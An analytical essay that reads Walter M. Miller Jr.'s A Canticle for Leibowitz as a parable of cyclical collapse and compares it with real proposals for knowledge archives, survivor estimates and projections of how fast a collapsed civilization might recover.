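# A Canticle for Leibowitz as a Parable of Civilizational Recovery and Recurring Catastrophe

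## The story, its origins and how critics read it

*A Canticle for Leibowitz* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Walter M. Miller Jr. (1923–1996). J. B. Lippincott published it in October 1959. It won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, in 1961 and has never gone out of print. The story begins six centuries after a nuclear war and spans about twelve hundred years, most of it in and around a Catholic abbey in the desert of the American Southwest. The monks preserve what remains of twentieth-century science, mostly without understanding it. The outside world slowly relearns that science, then fights a second nuclear war.

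### The plot

The first war, which later generations call the Flame Deluge, ends twentieth-century civilization. Its survivors blame the people who made the weapons possible. In the backlash, called the Simplification, mobs burn books and kill scientists first, then eventually anyone who can read. Isaac Edward Leibowitz, a Jewish electrical engineer who had worked for the American military, hides from the mobs in a Cistercian monastery. He gives up the search for his lost wife, becomes a priest, and gets the Church's permission to found an order that will hide and copy books. Mobs eventually catch and kill him. The writings and relics his monks save are called the Memorabilia.

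"Fiat Homo" ("Let there be man"), the first of the book's three parts, opens in the 26th century. Brother Francis, a seventeen-year-old novice on a solitary Lenten vigil, meets an old wanderer who marks a stone for him with two Hebrew letters. Francis lifts the stone and uncovers a fallout shelter. The papers inside seem to have belonged to Leibowitz and include a shopping list for pastrami and bagels. His abbot, Arkos, worries that such a convenient find will hurt the case for making Leibowitz a saint, but it eventually helps. Francis spends fifteen years making a gilded copy of a blueprint from the shelter, and dies from an arrow between the eyes on his way home from New Rome.

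By 3174, when "Fiat Lux" ("Let there be light") begins, city-states and scholarship are coming back. Thon Taddeo, the leading secular scholar of the age, travels to the abbey to study the Memorabilia. He finds that a monk there has already built an electric lamp, and he quarrels with the abbot, Dom Paulo, over scholars' responsibility for how rulers use their work. Meanwhile, his cousin and patron Hannegan, the ruler of Texarkana, is outmanoeuvring his neighbours and breaking with the Church. The wanderer is apparently still alive, now a hermit called Benjamin. Brians (2016), in *Study Materials*, explains that the character draws on the medieval legend of the Wandering Jew, a man who sent Christ away from his doorstep and must walk the earth until Christ returns.

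"Fiat Voluntas Tua" ("Thy will be done") takes place in 3781. Two superpowers, the Atlantic Confederacy and the Asian Coalition, have nuclear weapons, starships and colonies around other stars, and their fifty-year cold war becomes open war. As the bombs fall, a ship the Church has prepared leaves with clergy, children and the Memorabilia, while the last abbot, Zerchi, dies under the rubble of the abbey beside a skull with an arrow hole. The book ends with a shark that has fled the fallout into deep water and is very hungry.

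### Three magazine stories

Miller was an engineer by training and wrote quickly for the science fiction magazines. In *The Lost Canticles of Walter M. Miller, Jr*, the critic David N. Samuelson (1976) counted forty-one stories between January 1951 and August 1957, after which Miller published almost nothing apart from the novel. Three of the stories make up the book: "A Canticle for Leibowitz" (April 1955), "And the Light Is Risen" (August 1956) and "The Last Canticle" (February 1957), all in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Miller had not planned a series, and he said it dawned on him only during the third that "this isn't three novelettes, it's a novel."

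He then revised all three, adding characters and a good deal of Latin. Alexandra Olsen compared the two versions and noticed that the changes also made the book more cyclical. The first abbot, called Father Juan in the magazine, became Arkos, so the abbots' names now run from A to Z. A novel assembled this way is called a fix-up. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Fixing the Future*, groups Miller's with two others from the Cold War, Ray Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles* and Clifford Simak's *City*, which also treat human progress as cyclical or at least nonlinear. The form may have encouraged this theme, since three stories set centuries apart almost have to be about what changes and what recurs.

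### Monte Cassino

Most accounts of the book's origins start with an air raid. Miller flew over Italy as a radio operator and tail gunner, on more than fifty-five sorties according to Penguin Random House's *Walter Miller*. One target, in February 1944, was the abbey of Monte Cassino, the birthplace of the Benedictine order, whose monks had copied ancient books through the early Middle Ages. There were no German troops in the monastery, only a few monks and more than a hundred townspeople. In the usual telling, guilt over the raid led Miller to become a Catholic and then to write the novel. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Canticle for Today* (2019) gives a simple version of this account, in which the raid shook Miller deeply and he became obsessed with preserving culture after catastrophe. Searls, in *The sci-fi classic that rose out of Monte Cassino's ruins*, likewise treats Miller's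 view of the smoke from the rear turret as the catalyst.

Miller's testimony, much of which appears in The American Interest's *The Miracle of Canticle* (2019), only partly fits this. He said he had felt no compunction about bombing the abbey at the time, and he remembered combat as "grim, ungodly fun." He felt remorse later and wrote about it openly in "The Wolf Pack" (1953), in which a bomber pilot dreams of an Italian woman who calls him a murderer. He did not connect the abbey with the Leibowitz stories until he was drafting the scene in which Zerchi lies in the ruins, when he thought, "Good God, is this the abbey at Monte Cassino?" That scene is in the third story, and Miller had by then written the first two, which already included the order, its founder and its salvaged papers.

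Miller granted that pity for the Italian civilians probably had something to do with his conversion, but he dismissed the idea that the raid led directly to it as "a silly superstition." He was baptized in 1947, drifted in and out of the Church through the 1950s, and described the novel as an attempt to define his own relationship to it.

Miller's early magazine stories are a further reason for doubt, because he was writing about ruined societies and garbled knowledge from 1951 on. Samuelson found five earlier stories about rebuilding after technology fails. In one, "It Takes a Thief" (1952), the descendants of colonists on Mars keep the old science as ritual sayings, each owned by one person, and the hero has to steal enough of them to work out that the planet's life-support system is in danger. So the raid probably explains the rubble in the last chapters better than it explains the idea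 of the book. Miller may not be the best witness here. The novelist Joe Haldeman, whom Searls quotes, thought he "had post-traumatic stress disorder for 30 years before it had a name." Still, the parable seems to owe more to the years Miller spent trying out in stories how a society might lose its technology and get it back than to private penance.

### First reviews

The book received mixed reviews from publications that normally ignored science fiction. *The New Yorker* called Miller a "dull, ashy writer." *Time* admired his landscape of disaster but thought the book intellectually slight, while Edmund Fuller, on the front page of the *Chicago Tribune*'s book section, called it "an extraordinary novel." In *The New York Times* in 1978, the astronomer Carl Sagan complained about unrealistic science fiction but listed *Canticle* among the exceptions, stories so well built that "they sweep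 me along before I have even a chance to be critical." Samuelson thought too many critics took Miller for a Catholic apologist and missed how much room he gives to the scientists' side of the argument.

### Cyclical history

David Seed (2000) records in *Imagining the Worst* that American magazines began printing graphic accounts of nuclear attacks on the United States almost as soon as the Second World War ended. Miller added a longer timescale. In an earlier book on Cold War science fiction, Seed argued that it was *Canticle* that showed "recurrence taking place in a narrative spanning centuries." Samuelson went further and called the cycle of technological progress and regress the novel's "foundation-stone."

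The critic David Cowart matched the three parts to phases of Western history. "Fiat Homo" is the age of faith after the fall of Rome, when the Church preserves civilization. "Fiat Lux" is the Renaissance, when secular learning separates from religion and the state from the Church; Hannegan resembles Henry VIII, and Thon Taddeo resembles Galileo or Newton. "Fiat Voluntas Tua" is the twentieth century, which has abundant technology but neglects the spirit. The novel also repeats single words. Doherty (2009), in *Future Hell*, quotes a pun that Seed noticed. A monk who gets a shock from the abbey's electrical machine cries "Lucifer!", and in the last part "Lucifer is fallen" is the code for a nuclear explosion.

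The match with European history makes the plot feel inevitable, since the reader already knows what comes after a Renaissance. But it is thin evidence about real civilizations. The first two parts borrow from events that happened only once, in one region, after the fall of one empire, and the nuclear war that ends the third part was still only a fear in 1959.

### Sin or plain pessimism

Critics disagree about what drives the cycle and whether anything could stop it. In the religious reading, the cause is original sin, which Christian doctrine describes as an inherited fault that people cannot repair by their own efforts. Zerchi states this view most clearly, after arguing with a doctor who wants to offer euthanasia to dying radiation victims and who says suffering is the only evil he believes in. Zerchi considers less suffering and more security proper aims for a society, but not its only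 aims or the only basis of its laws. He thinks people who live for nothing else grow more impatient as they get nearer to paradise, and end with "maximum suffering and minimum security." If he is right, better science cannot break the cycle, because ignorance does not cause it.

Miller had tried the idea before. In "The Ties that Bind" (1954), set twenty thousand years from now, a man from a wholly peaceful Earth picks up a sword and finds it seems to fit his hand. Samuelson reads this as a version of original sin, a capacity for killing that evolution has not removed.

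The same readers find hope in the ending. As Zerchi dies, a two-headed tomato seller comes to him through the ruins. Her second head, Rachel, has just woken. Rachel refuses baptism and gives him communion, and Miller implies that she is free of original sin. Sobriquet Magazine's *Sobriquet 71.2* (2011) summarizes an essay by Frank David Klevitt, who read the novel as Christian prophecy and found some optimism even in its bleakest places. John Clute, in SF Encyclopedia's *Miller, Walter M, Jr*, calls the cyclical pattern "anything but defeatist", because the story takes the Second Coming literally and history therefore has a goal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay offers a more limited hope. It holds that the monks are right to try, though nothing guarantees that the culture on the ship will be wiser than the last one.

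Terry Bisson, the novelist who finished Miller's sequel after Miller's death, read him differently. In *A Canticle for Miller*, Bisson wrote that "Miller's history is cyclical (nothing gets better)," though he added that Miller loved and forgave people all the same. Liukkonen, in *Walter M. Miller, Jr*, calls the vision pessimistic and Spenglerian, after Oswald Spengler, the German writer who held that cultures grow and die like organisms. The darkest reading concerns the wanderer's stone, whose two letters could spell a Hebrew word for a mocker, someone who will not heed a warning. According to Sobriquet Magazine's summary, a critic named Hillier thought the stone was mocking humanity because the same drive that gets people out of the rubble will make more of it. The American Interest essay sees a similar irony in the monks, who lovingly copy the learning that destroyed their ancestors.

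Late in life Miller leaned towards that last view. In 1985 he blamed the nuclear threat on the West's "idolatry of Logos", its worship of reason. This is weak evidence for what he meant in 1959, because he said it a quarter of a century after the novel, and Samuelson found no hint in the early stories of collapse and rebuilding that technological progress itself was at fault.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Klevitt's hope and Clute's both depend on God. Apart from that hope, they expect what Bisson expects, that civilization on Earth will rise and fall again. Only the Foreign Policy Research Institute's reader hopes for a different result next time, and the novel offers little support for this beyond a ship's escape.

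### The parable as a set of claims

Even without the theology, the plot describes what happens to a civilization after a catastrophe. Writers on existential risk discuss the same subject in drier terms.

A civilizational collapse is a drastic, lasting, worldwide loss of population or of political, economic or social complexity. The Flame Deluge and the Simplification together cause one. Recovery is the return of a collapsed civilization to a stated level of technology and organization. The level has to be stated because Miller's city-states of 3174 have recovered to something like the Renaissance, while the superpowers of 3781 have passed the twentieth century. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The Flame Deluge is not one because people recover from it, but a collapse from which humanity could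 never recover would be. The second war is hard to classify because its outcome depends on what happens to the survivors and the colonies.

In these terms the story makes three claims:

1. Knowledge can be carried through a collapse, even by people who do not understand it.
2. Civilization then rebuilds, up to the level of nuclear weapons and beyond.
3. The rebuilt civilization destroys itself again.

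Miller's plot links the survival of books, the rebuilding of civilization and another nuclear war, but these need not go together. The books might survive without anyone rebuilding, or people might rebuild without the books. A civilization that had recovered everything, including nuclear weapons, might not use those weapons.

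## Keeping knowledge through a collapse

The novel treats the survival of knowledge in more practical detail than the other two claims. In *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (Miller, 1959), people destroy most of the old learning on purpose. The mobs of the Simplification raise their children to hate learning, so the attacks recur into the fourth generation. Neglect slowly destroys more of it, regardless of its importance. Six centuries later, the monks cannot name the man who ruled from the "White Palace" in the late sixties, but they have a written record that Leibowitz's wife had a gold tooth.

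### Smuggling, memorizing and copying

Leibowitz's order protects books from the mobs in two ways. "Bookleggers" smuggle books into the desert and bury them in kegs. "Memorizers" learn whole volumes by heart, in case a mob tortures a smuggler into revealing where the kegs are. Nobody can dig up and burn a memorized book, but it is lost if its memorizer dies. A great deal is lost under both methods, because mobs find some of the kegs and there are never many memorizers. When the violence ends, the order has a few kegs of original books and some texts that monks have written out from memory.

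After that, the main threat is decay. Ink fades, so the monks have to recopy each technical drawing every century or two for readers who may never come. They support themselves with work that people want now, selling missals and encyclopaedias to the clergy and hiring out scribes. Brother Jeris, one of the monks, wants to build a printing press, but his abbot refuses because the abbey lacks the paper and ink and nobody outside wants cheap books.

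The Church outlives the states around it. The papacy leaves Rome and moves several times in under twenty years, yet six centuries later the Church is still the only body that carries news across the continent. The order's monks also go on waiting after their founders' prediction fails. The founders thought the fourth or fifth generation would probably want its heritage back. They did not foresee how quickly people who lose one culture make another, in this case one in which "simpleton" meant "citizen".

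The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes long-term thinking, faces the practical problem of designing such an institution. In *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years*, its executive director, Rose, asks how to make one "whose customer is civilization". One long-lived model he has looked at is the family-run hotel, but he doubts it would work for this purpose.

Medieval monks preserved books less deliberately than Miller's monks do. Utopia or Dystopia's *Knowledge and Power, Or Dark Thoughts In Winter* draws on Stephen Greenblatt's history *The Swerve*, according to which some orders required monks to read, so monasteries needed books and the monks copied them. They were not preparing for a revival of learning, and they were not allowed to discuss the books while they worked. This gives some support to a reader who told Rezabek, the designer of an archive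 called Vessel, that planned archiving was unnecessary. But copying out of habit preserves only the books that people happen to copy, and much ancient writing did not survive.

### The blueprint

Brother Francis becomes a copyist and copies blueprints in his spare time. He practises on other drawings first. One has a label that lists speeds and horsepower and ends in "SQUIRREL CAGE". Francis doesn't know that this is a common type of electric motor, named for the shape of its rotor, and cannot see how it would hold a squirrel. He then starts on the print with Leibowitz's name on it, the "Transistorized Control System for Unit Six-B".

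Jeris teases Francis by asking what the diagram's title means, and Francis answers that it is the name of the diagram. When Jeris asks what the diagram represents, Francis says it represents the transistorized control system for unit six-B. His search of the abbey's files has led him only from one statement to another. He knows that the drawing concerns "Circuit Design", that there was once an art or science called Electronics, that its subject was the electron, and that one source calls the electron a "Negative Twist of Nothingness".

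Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person can know that a moving bicycle stays upright and not know how to ride one. Francis barely has the first kind of knowledge, since he can repeat sentences about electronics but does not understand them. Even if he understood the diagram, he could not make a transistor, because that takes very pure materials, special tools and practised hands, none of which a circuit diagram shows.

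Francis's ignorance also makes copying slow. He spends months spreading blue ink around tiny white letters, as earlier copyists had, until he learns from a scrap of an encyclopaedia that the white-on-blue scheme was a side effect of a cheap way of reproducing drawings. A copyist who does not understand a document cannot tell which features matter, so he has to keep them all. When Francis designs his illuminated version, he moves the parts list onto scrolls and draws a vine over the diagram, but he "dared change nothing that he did not understand". Robbers on the road to New Rome mistake the gilded copy, his fifteen years' work, for the original, so they steal it and let him keep the real blueprint.

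Decoding is slower still. Brother Sarl, who is over eighty and nearly blind, has found a mathematical way to restore missing words in half-burned pages. Working about five hours a week, he has restored four pages in forty years, or roughly 2,600 hours a page. He expects the rest to go faster, but dies after finishing a fifth page. Six centuries later, the monk who builds the electric lamp credits the theories of the visiting scholar, Thon Taddeo, who thinks the Memorabilia could take decades to analyse. So the archive is most useful to people who have already worked out much of the science. It can save them time and confirm their guesses, but that is much less than restarting science from nothing.

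The monks hope an "Integrator" will one day fit the surviving pieces of knowledge together. Utopia or Dystopia (which miscopies the word as "Interrogator") treats this reliance on a future interpreter as the weak point of any archive, because survivors may lose the ability to understand what remains, and nobody can predict where the gaps will be. It suggests that scientists, linguists and teachers write texts designed to re-establish a science for readers who start with almost no scientific knowledge.

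Real losses of know-how are milder. In *Just a Handy Guide for Rebooting Civilization*, Besner describes NASA employees taking apart the F-1 engines of the Saturn V moon rocket to learn how an earlier team had built them. That team had worked by hand and in a hurry, and had not written everything down properly. This was about as easy as a recovery could be, since the new team were rocket engineers and had the engines in front of them. A French household manual from 1393 gives the reader less information. It tells cooks to keep milk from turning, without explaining how, and to clean guts with a wire "as long as a gauge-rod", a length Besner cannot identify.

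### Archives, manuals and kits

Several people have proposed preserving knowledge before a catastrophe, rather than after one as Leibowitz does. Dartnell's *The Knowledge* is a one-volume guide for survivors. Kevin Kelly, a writer and Long Now Foundation board member, imagines a mountaintop vault in his Technium essay *The Library of Utility*. The foundation began building a related collection, the Manual for Civilization, in 2014. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, propose spreading copies of such material around the world. They are *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* and *Civilization Recovery Kits*.

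| Proposal | What it stores | Where and in what form | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Knowledge* | Basic science, practical instructions, the scientific method | A printed book, wherever someone owns one | A small band of survivors | Published |
| Library of Utility | Practical know-how only, with no literature, history or philosophy | Documents in a vault on a remote mountain | Anyone who makes the journey | An idea, which Long Now drew on |
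| Manual for Civilization | About 3,500 books, from midwifery to science fiction | Paper in a San Francisco café-bar, with digital copies planned | Visitors now, rebuilders in principle | On display; size uncertain |
| Restart manuals | Parts of Wikipedia and ten important books | Paper at 100 sites, such as bunkers, submarines and an Antarctic base | Survivors in likely refuges | No sign that anyone has made them |
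| Recovery kits | Wikipedia, a laptop, a hand-cranked generator, a radio, a map of other kits | Boxes in libraries, museums and stations | 10,000 to 100,000 survivors worldwide | Proposed in 2022; no sign that anyone has built them |

Dartnell comes closest to dealing with Francis's problem, because he explains why things work. People smoked food for centuries without knowing about microbes, but his readers learn why smoke preserves food, as well as how to turn a fridge into a smokehouse and build a microscope to see the microbes. He also stresses that technologies depend heavily on one another. A radio, for example, is useless to people who cannot get the materials or generate the electricity.

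The proposals differ on where to store knowledge. A remote mountain protects Kelly's vault from looters, but survivors would have to know about it and be able to get there. The recovery kits would sit where people are likely to look, which also makes them likely to be stolen. Their proposer tentatively suggests a lock that stays shut as long as there is electricity, but the first ordinary power cut would presumably open it. If 100,000 survivors were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have about 1,500 square kilometres, so the map and the radio might matter more than the encyclopaedia.

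Storage is a trade-off between how much a medium holds and how easily people can read it. All of English Wikipedia, with pictures, fits on a phone. Long Now's Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc etched with 13,000 pages about human languages, should last a very long time, but reading it takes a microscope. Utopia or Dystopia therefore suggests tiers, with the most essential knowledge on large metal discs, important works on durable paper and the rest in digital form or in DNA. The proposer of the recovery kits would be content to replace the hardware every twenty years or so, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody to replace it. Another commenter points out that paper is also hard to preserve and that archivists need special training to do it. The monks avoided these problems by keeping up a community that recopied everything, but none of the five proposals includes such a community.

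Having few survivors also limits what technology people could use. One commenter on the recovery kits thinks that most post-1950 technology would be useless to so few people for many generations, except as a guide to scavenged machines, and that even a working railway needs "an entire small civilization". Materials matter as well as instructions. In a simulation in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026), the share of resources a society regained after collapse was one of the two strongest influences. A reply to *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* suggests placing equipment and training somewhere like New Zealand, which imports much of its technology. This seems the best idea in either thread, since people who practise a skill every day do not have to decode instructions for it.

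The Manual for Civilization is the only one of these archives that anyone has clearly started to build, and its present size is hard to establish. In an undated account, the Long Now Foundation counted 1,007 books on the shelves and about 1,400 approved titles. It planned to collect some 5,000 suggestions and cut them to the 3,500 or so that would fit. *Long Now Foundation*, an encyclopaedia entry in its March 2026 version, puts the collection at "over 3,500 books", which may repeat the target. The founder of Wikiciv, a similar project, found Dartnell's book too cursory and objected that the Manual was 3,500 paper books in one corner of San Francisco, according to *Long Now Foundation*, a page in an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The objection is fair if the Manual is meant as a backup, but in its first plan the foundation mainly wanted the conversation that choosing the books would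 start.

Most of the people who cite Miller on preserving knowledge are not the ones making these plans. The two forum threads, Long Now's descriptions of the Manual and the publisher's description of Dartnell's book don't mention the novel. Kelly's model is the Svalbard seed bank, which stores crop seeds in the Arctic. Shuster (2006), in *A Canticle for Leibowitz and The Fictional World of Archives*, reviews the novel as a working archivist who reports having read it "about 150 times". The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay uses it to argue that preserving culture is endless and thankless work, and cites the hermit's warning that others will take the monks' books. SSRC's *Mediaseeds and the Carrier Bag of Survival* focuses more on how storytelling and belief carry memory through a collapse. Only Utopia or Dystopia moves from discussing the novel to proposing a storage plan.

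### Choosing what to leave out

The proposer of the recovery kits wants to save knowledge and "let people figure out what to do with it." A commenter on *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* objects that human-made catastrophes are arguably much more likely than natural ones, and that technology makes them possible. A fair sample of today's knowledge might therefore lead the next civilization into the same disaster, and a very durable archive might do the same to every later one. The commenter would include thorium reactors but not uranium ones, and would leave out literature that glorifies war or natural death. Another commenter would lock the manual in stages, each opening only to people who pass a test of their values. Whoever finds the manual could reach the industrial age within decades while everyone else is still in the stone age, so their values would shape the world.

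Choosing some books over others favours some values, as the Long Now Foundation admits. When its co-founder Stewart Brand picked 76 books for the Manual, the writer Maria Popova noticed that women had written only one, co-written another and edited a third. Popova then drew up her own list and found that no short list could be complete, because every group she included contained smaller groups she had left out. The foundation lets supporters vote between pairs of books, which gives more people a say, but only people who already like the foundation.

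The reactor example shows how hard it is to leave out only the dangerous part. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A reactor has to turn it into uranium-233, which can also be used in a bomb, and the reactor needs another nuclear fuel to start. Anyone who understood the thorium chapter would therefore know much of what the missing uranium chapter would have explained.

Removing dangerous knowledge from an archive is also difficult because other copies exist. Libraries and phones all over the world hold the same facts, and institutions such as the British Library keep material in vaults. In the novel, the mobs of the Simplification try to erase dangerous knowledge far more brutally than any editor would, but a few kegs of books survive. Even a complete erasure might only delay rediscovery. If an archive teaches the scientific method, as Dartnell does, its readers can rediscover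 what the editors removed, and without the method the archive would be much less useful. A delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to become better at living with dangerous technology, but nobody in either thread shows that they would.

An editor cannot warn people about a weapon and also hide that it is possible. The Memorabilia include such a warning, a story written like scripture in which wise men give each prince a terrible weapon so that all will fear to strike, and each prince decides that he can win by striking first. The monks preserve the story for centuries, and the second war comes anyway. It is plausible that people could know such a story by heart and still build the weapons, though a novel cannot prove it.

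The value tests look weakest. Their proposer assumes the tests "somehow ensure" that high scorers really care about the right things. A written test can only check answers, which an ambitious group could learn, and a group with tools could break the lock. People who failed might go without the pages on clean water. Passing also wouldn't show whether the finders' grandchildren, who would run the factories, would share their values.

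Deciding which knowledge to prioritize is more promising. A critic in the *Civilization Recovery Kits* thread would give survivors healthcare, agriculture and education, arguing that for generations their only concerns will be having children, feeding and teaching them, and keeping everyone alive. That knowledge is useful immediately, whereas a few thousand people could not build a reactor whatever their books contained. Another commenter sees no reason to discourage cheap kits but wants a closer evaluation before anyone pays for large ones, and guesses that making a rebuilt civilization wiser and better at cooperating matters more than ensuring that it gets rebuilt. That may well be true, but cooperation is harder to supply in a kit because it is largely know-how. Survivors could not learn it from a page of good principles, just as Francis could not make a transistor from his blueprint.

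## Whether a collapsed civilization would rebuild

Recovery in Miller's novel is slow. Electric light returns in 3174, about twelve centuries after the Flame Deluge, and starships exist by 3781, about eighteen centuries after it. The first interval is close to the roughly thirteen centuries between 476, when the last western Roman emperor lost his throne, and the early 1800s, when Humphry Davy demonstrated an electric arc lamp in London. Miller probably based the pace of recovery, like the plot, on European history.

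### The treadmill lamp

Miller shows what he thought recovery needs most clearly in the scene where electric light returns, which he first published in The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1956). Brother Kornhoer mounts four wagon wheels on one axle and winds them with copper wire made from coins. Four monks push a treadmill to spin the wheels. Another sits on a ladder and adjusts the gap between two carbon rods, where the light appears. Kornhoer knows that the ancients had a second kind of lamp, but it needs a vacuum inside a bulb and metals he cannot find.

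No document in the abbey explains how to build a generator. Kornhoer has pieced the design together from scattered references and the scholar's theory of how electricity moves, which the scholar worked out without seeing the abbey's books. When the lamp comes on, the scholar is appalled because he assumes the monks have been hiding electric light for centuries, even as he struggled to explain electricity.

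The harder part of rebuilding is making new discoveries, and the scholar's physics might well have led to a lamp without the archive, though later. The abbot reflects that "cultures sprang from peoples and not from musty tomes."

The scholar can do physics because his cousin Hannegan, who signs his letters with an X, supports an academy. The abbot guesses that Hannegan keeps scholars for prestige, and worries about what will happen if he notices that applied science brings wealth and power. Hannegan is also arming the nomads of the Plains against a neighbouring state while secretly spreading disease among their cattle. This renaissance therefore depends more on patronage than on peace, and its patron funds it through conquest. Few people take part in it. Even in the village near the abbey, where literacy is unusually high, only eight per cent of people can read.

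The scholar doubts that the ancients had cars or aircraft, because nobody can find any remains. Peasants have long since beaten the metal into ploughs and hoes, so the old machines are gone by the time anyone in Miller's world is ready to learn from them.

### Survivors and food

A civilization can rebuild only if enough people survive its collapse, and few people study whether enough would. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may no longer exist. Rodriguez, a researcher who now works at the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, examined three hypothetical cases in which food, water, power and government had failed almost everywhere for more than six months. For each, she asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

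| Deaths in the catastrophe | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same but worse, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

These conclusions allow for an enormous second wave of deaths. Even in the mildest case, she expects survivors to fight over the food left in shops and warehouses. The remaining food would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years, a "grace period" in which they could learn to farm, hunt and fish. After that, she expects several tens of millions of the original four billion to survive indefinitely.

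Most city dwellers lack the skills they would need after a collapse. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, whose hundred-odd fit and well-supplied men died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But she estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom could carry on without modern systems.

Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered. If eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, though it is hard to see why groups that large would be so fragile. The calculation also assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', but Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter or a pandemic would hit many at once. She estimates that extinction becomes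 more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

In the two worse cases, a lot depends on growing food in the cold. David Denkenberger, a guest on 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), works on cheap, low-tech ways to feed everyone through such a period. If these methods worked, far fewer people would starve and the collapse might be less severe.

There is a strong case that humanity would survive, mainly because perhaps 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, could repopulate the Earth. It is much less certain that their descendants would ever regain industrial technology such as power stations.

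### How long it might take

Rodriguez also estimated how long it would take to get from hunting and gathering back to industry. Her estimate comes from an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She was not very worried about whether people would redevelop farming, since it began separately in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. But industrialization happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

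She assumed that once people are farming, industrialization has the same chance of happening each year. If the average wait is *μ* years, the chance that it has happened by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*μ*). With an average of 10,000 years, 5% of re-run histories would industrialize within about 500 years and 95% within about 30,000. In a more pessimistic version, she assumed that Britain was lucky and only a tenth of histories would have industrialized as early as ours did, which makes the average wait about 90,000 years.

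She then guessed how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge and books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

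Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years on the first assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 on the more pessimistic one. Miller's eighteen centuries fit inside both ranges, but so would almost any other figure he might have chosen. The true uncertainty is wider, because she divided only the average waits and left out the random variation in her own model. Even on the first assumption, an unlucky civilization could wait about 11,000 years.

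Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the part Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that part, the more optimistic estimate becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The Simplification is a plausible example of how it could fail. Rodriguez doubts that hostility to technology would last, because every group of survivors would have to maintain it for centuries. Miller's survivors stop killing educated people after a few generations, but by then they have lost their schools and universities, and rebuilding them takes most of a thousand years.

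The philosopher Toby Ord, with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall, used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000, which suggests that survivors would have a long time to rebuild. Rodriguez used this estimate to calculate a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would recover before a natural extinction. But she assumed that industry would return if people lasted long enough, which a sceptic would dispute. She has since come to think that permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mostly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

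Some people expect a much quicker recovery, within a century or two, because survivors would know that aircraft and antibiotics are possible, which the original inventors did not. They compare survivors to poor countries that industrialized late and caught up fast by copying. The point about knowledge is good, but those countries could also buy machines and fuel from abroad, which survivors could not do.

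None of these figures draws on the novel. The people who cite its account of recovery are mostly critics and essayists. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay praises how well Miller imagines new states emerging after an empire falls, and Utopia or Dystopia uses the book to show the dark side of science. Both use the novel as an illustration. It can hardly be evidence of how fast a civilization would recover, since Miller made up the dates. Dartnell, who wrote a guide for survivors, told 80,000 Hours that "some cracking books" had explored the idea of libraries for restarting civilization, but did not name them.

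### Fuel and old machines

Early industry relied on coal that people could reach with simple tools and on oil near the surface. Much of that fuel is gone. The philosopher William MacAskill gives this as one reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, so that survivors of a disaster would have some left.

Dartnell thinks the worry is right about oil but overstated for coal. He told 80,000 Hours that plenty of coal remains close to the surface in places such as China and Russia. Survivors elsewhere might not be able to reach it, and a collapse a century or two from now might leave much less, so he also worked out how people could manage without coal. Medieval technologies such as watermills and windmills can generate electricity with magnets and copper wire. Mirrors can focus sunlight to boil water and drive a steam turbine. Charcoal can smelt metal, and he believes that much of Brazil's steel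 industry still uses it. Metal would be less of a problem than fuel, because a ruined skyscraper would be a rich source of iron even after a thousand years of rust.

A recovering society could not make solar panels early on. They need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, and a society able to make it would already have plenty of energy. Dartnell sees the same problem in many everyday goods, since something that costs 99p in a supermarket can depend on a huge industry that the buyer never sees. Survivors would therefore need simpler designs that they could build and repair themselves. Kornhoer, for example, uses carbon rods because he cannot make a bulb.

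Leftover parts could save a lot of time if people use them before they disappear. The first precise metal screw threads took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but one salvaged screw can help make many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

Dartnell's route seems good enough for a small industrial society but gets harder as the society grows. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little over the 40,000 needed to support one European's way of life. High heat is harder to supply than electricity, because making steel and cement takes so much of it. Abandoned farmland would return to forest within a decade or two and provide charcoal, but a growing population would want the land back for food. Dartnell points out that England was already running short of wood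 near its towns in Elizabethan times, which is partly why it turned to coal. Brazil's charcoal-fired steelmaking is only a partial test, because it can rely on machines and transport that run on fossil fuels.

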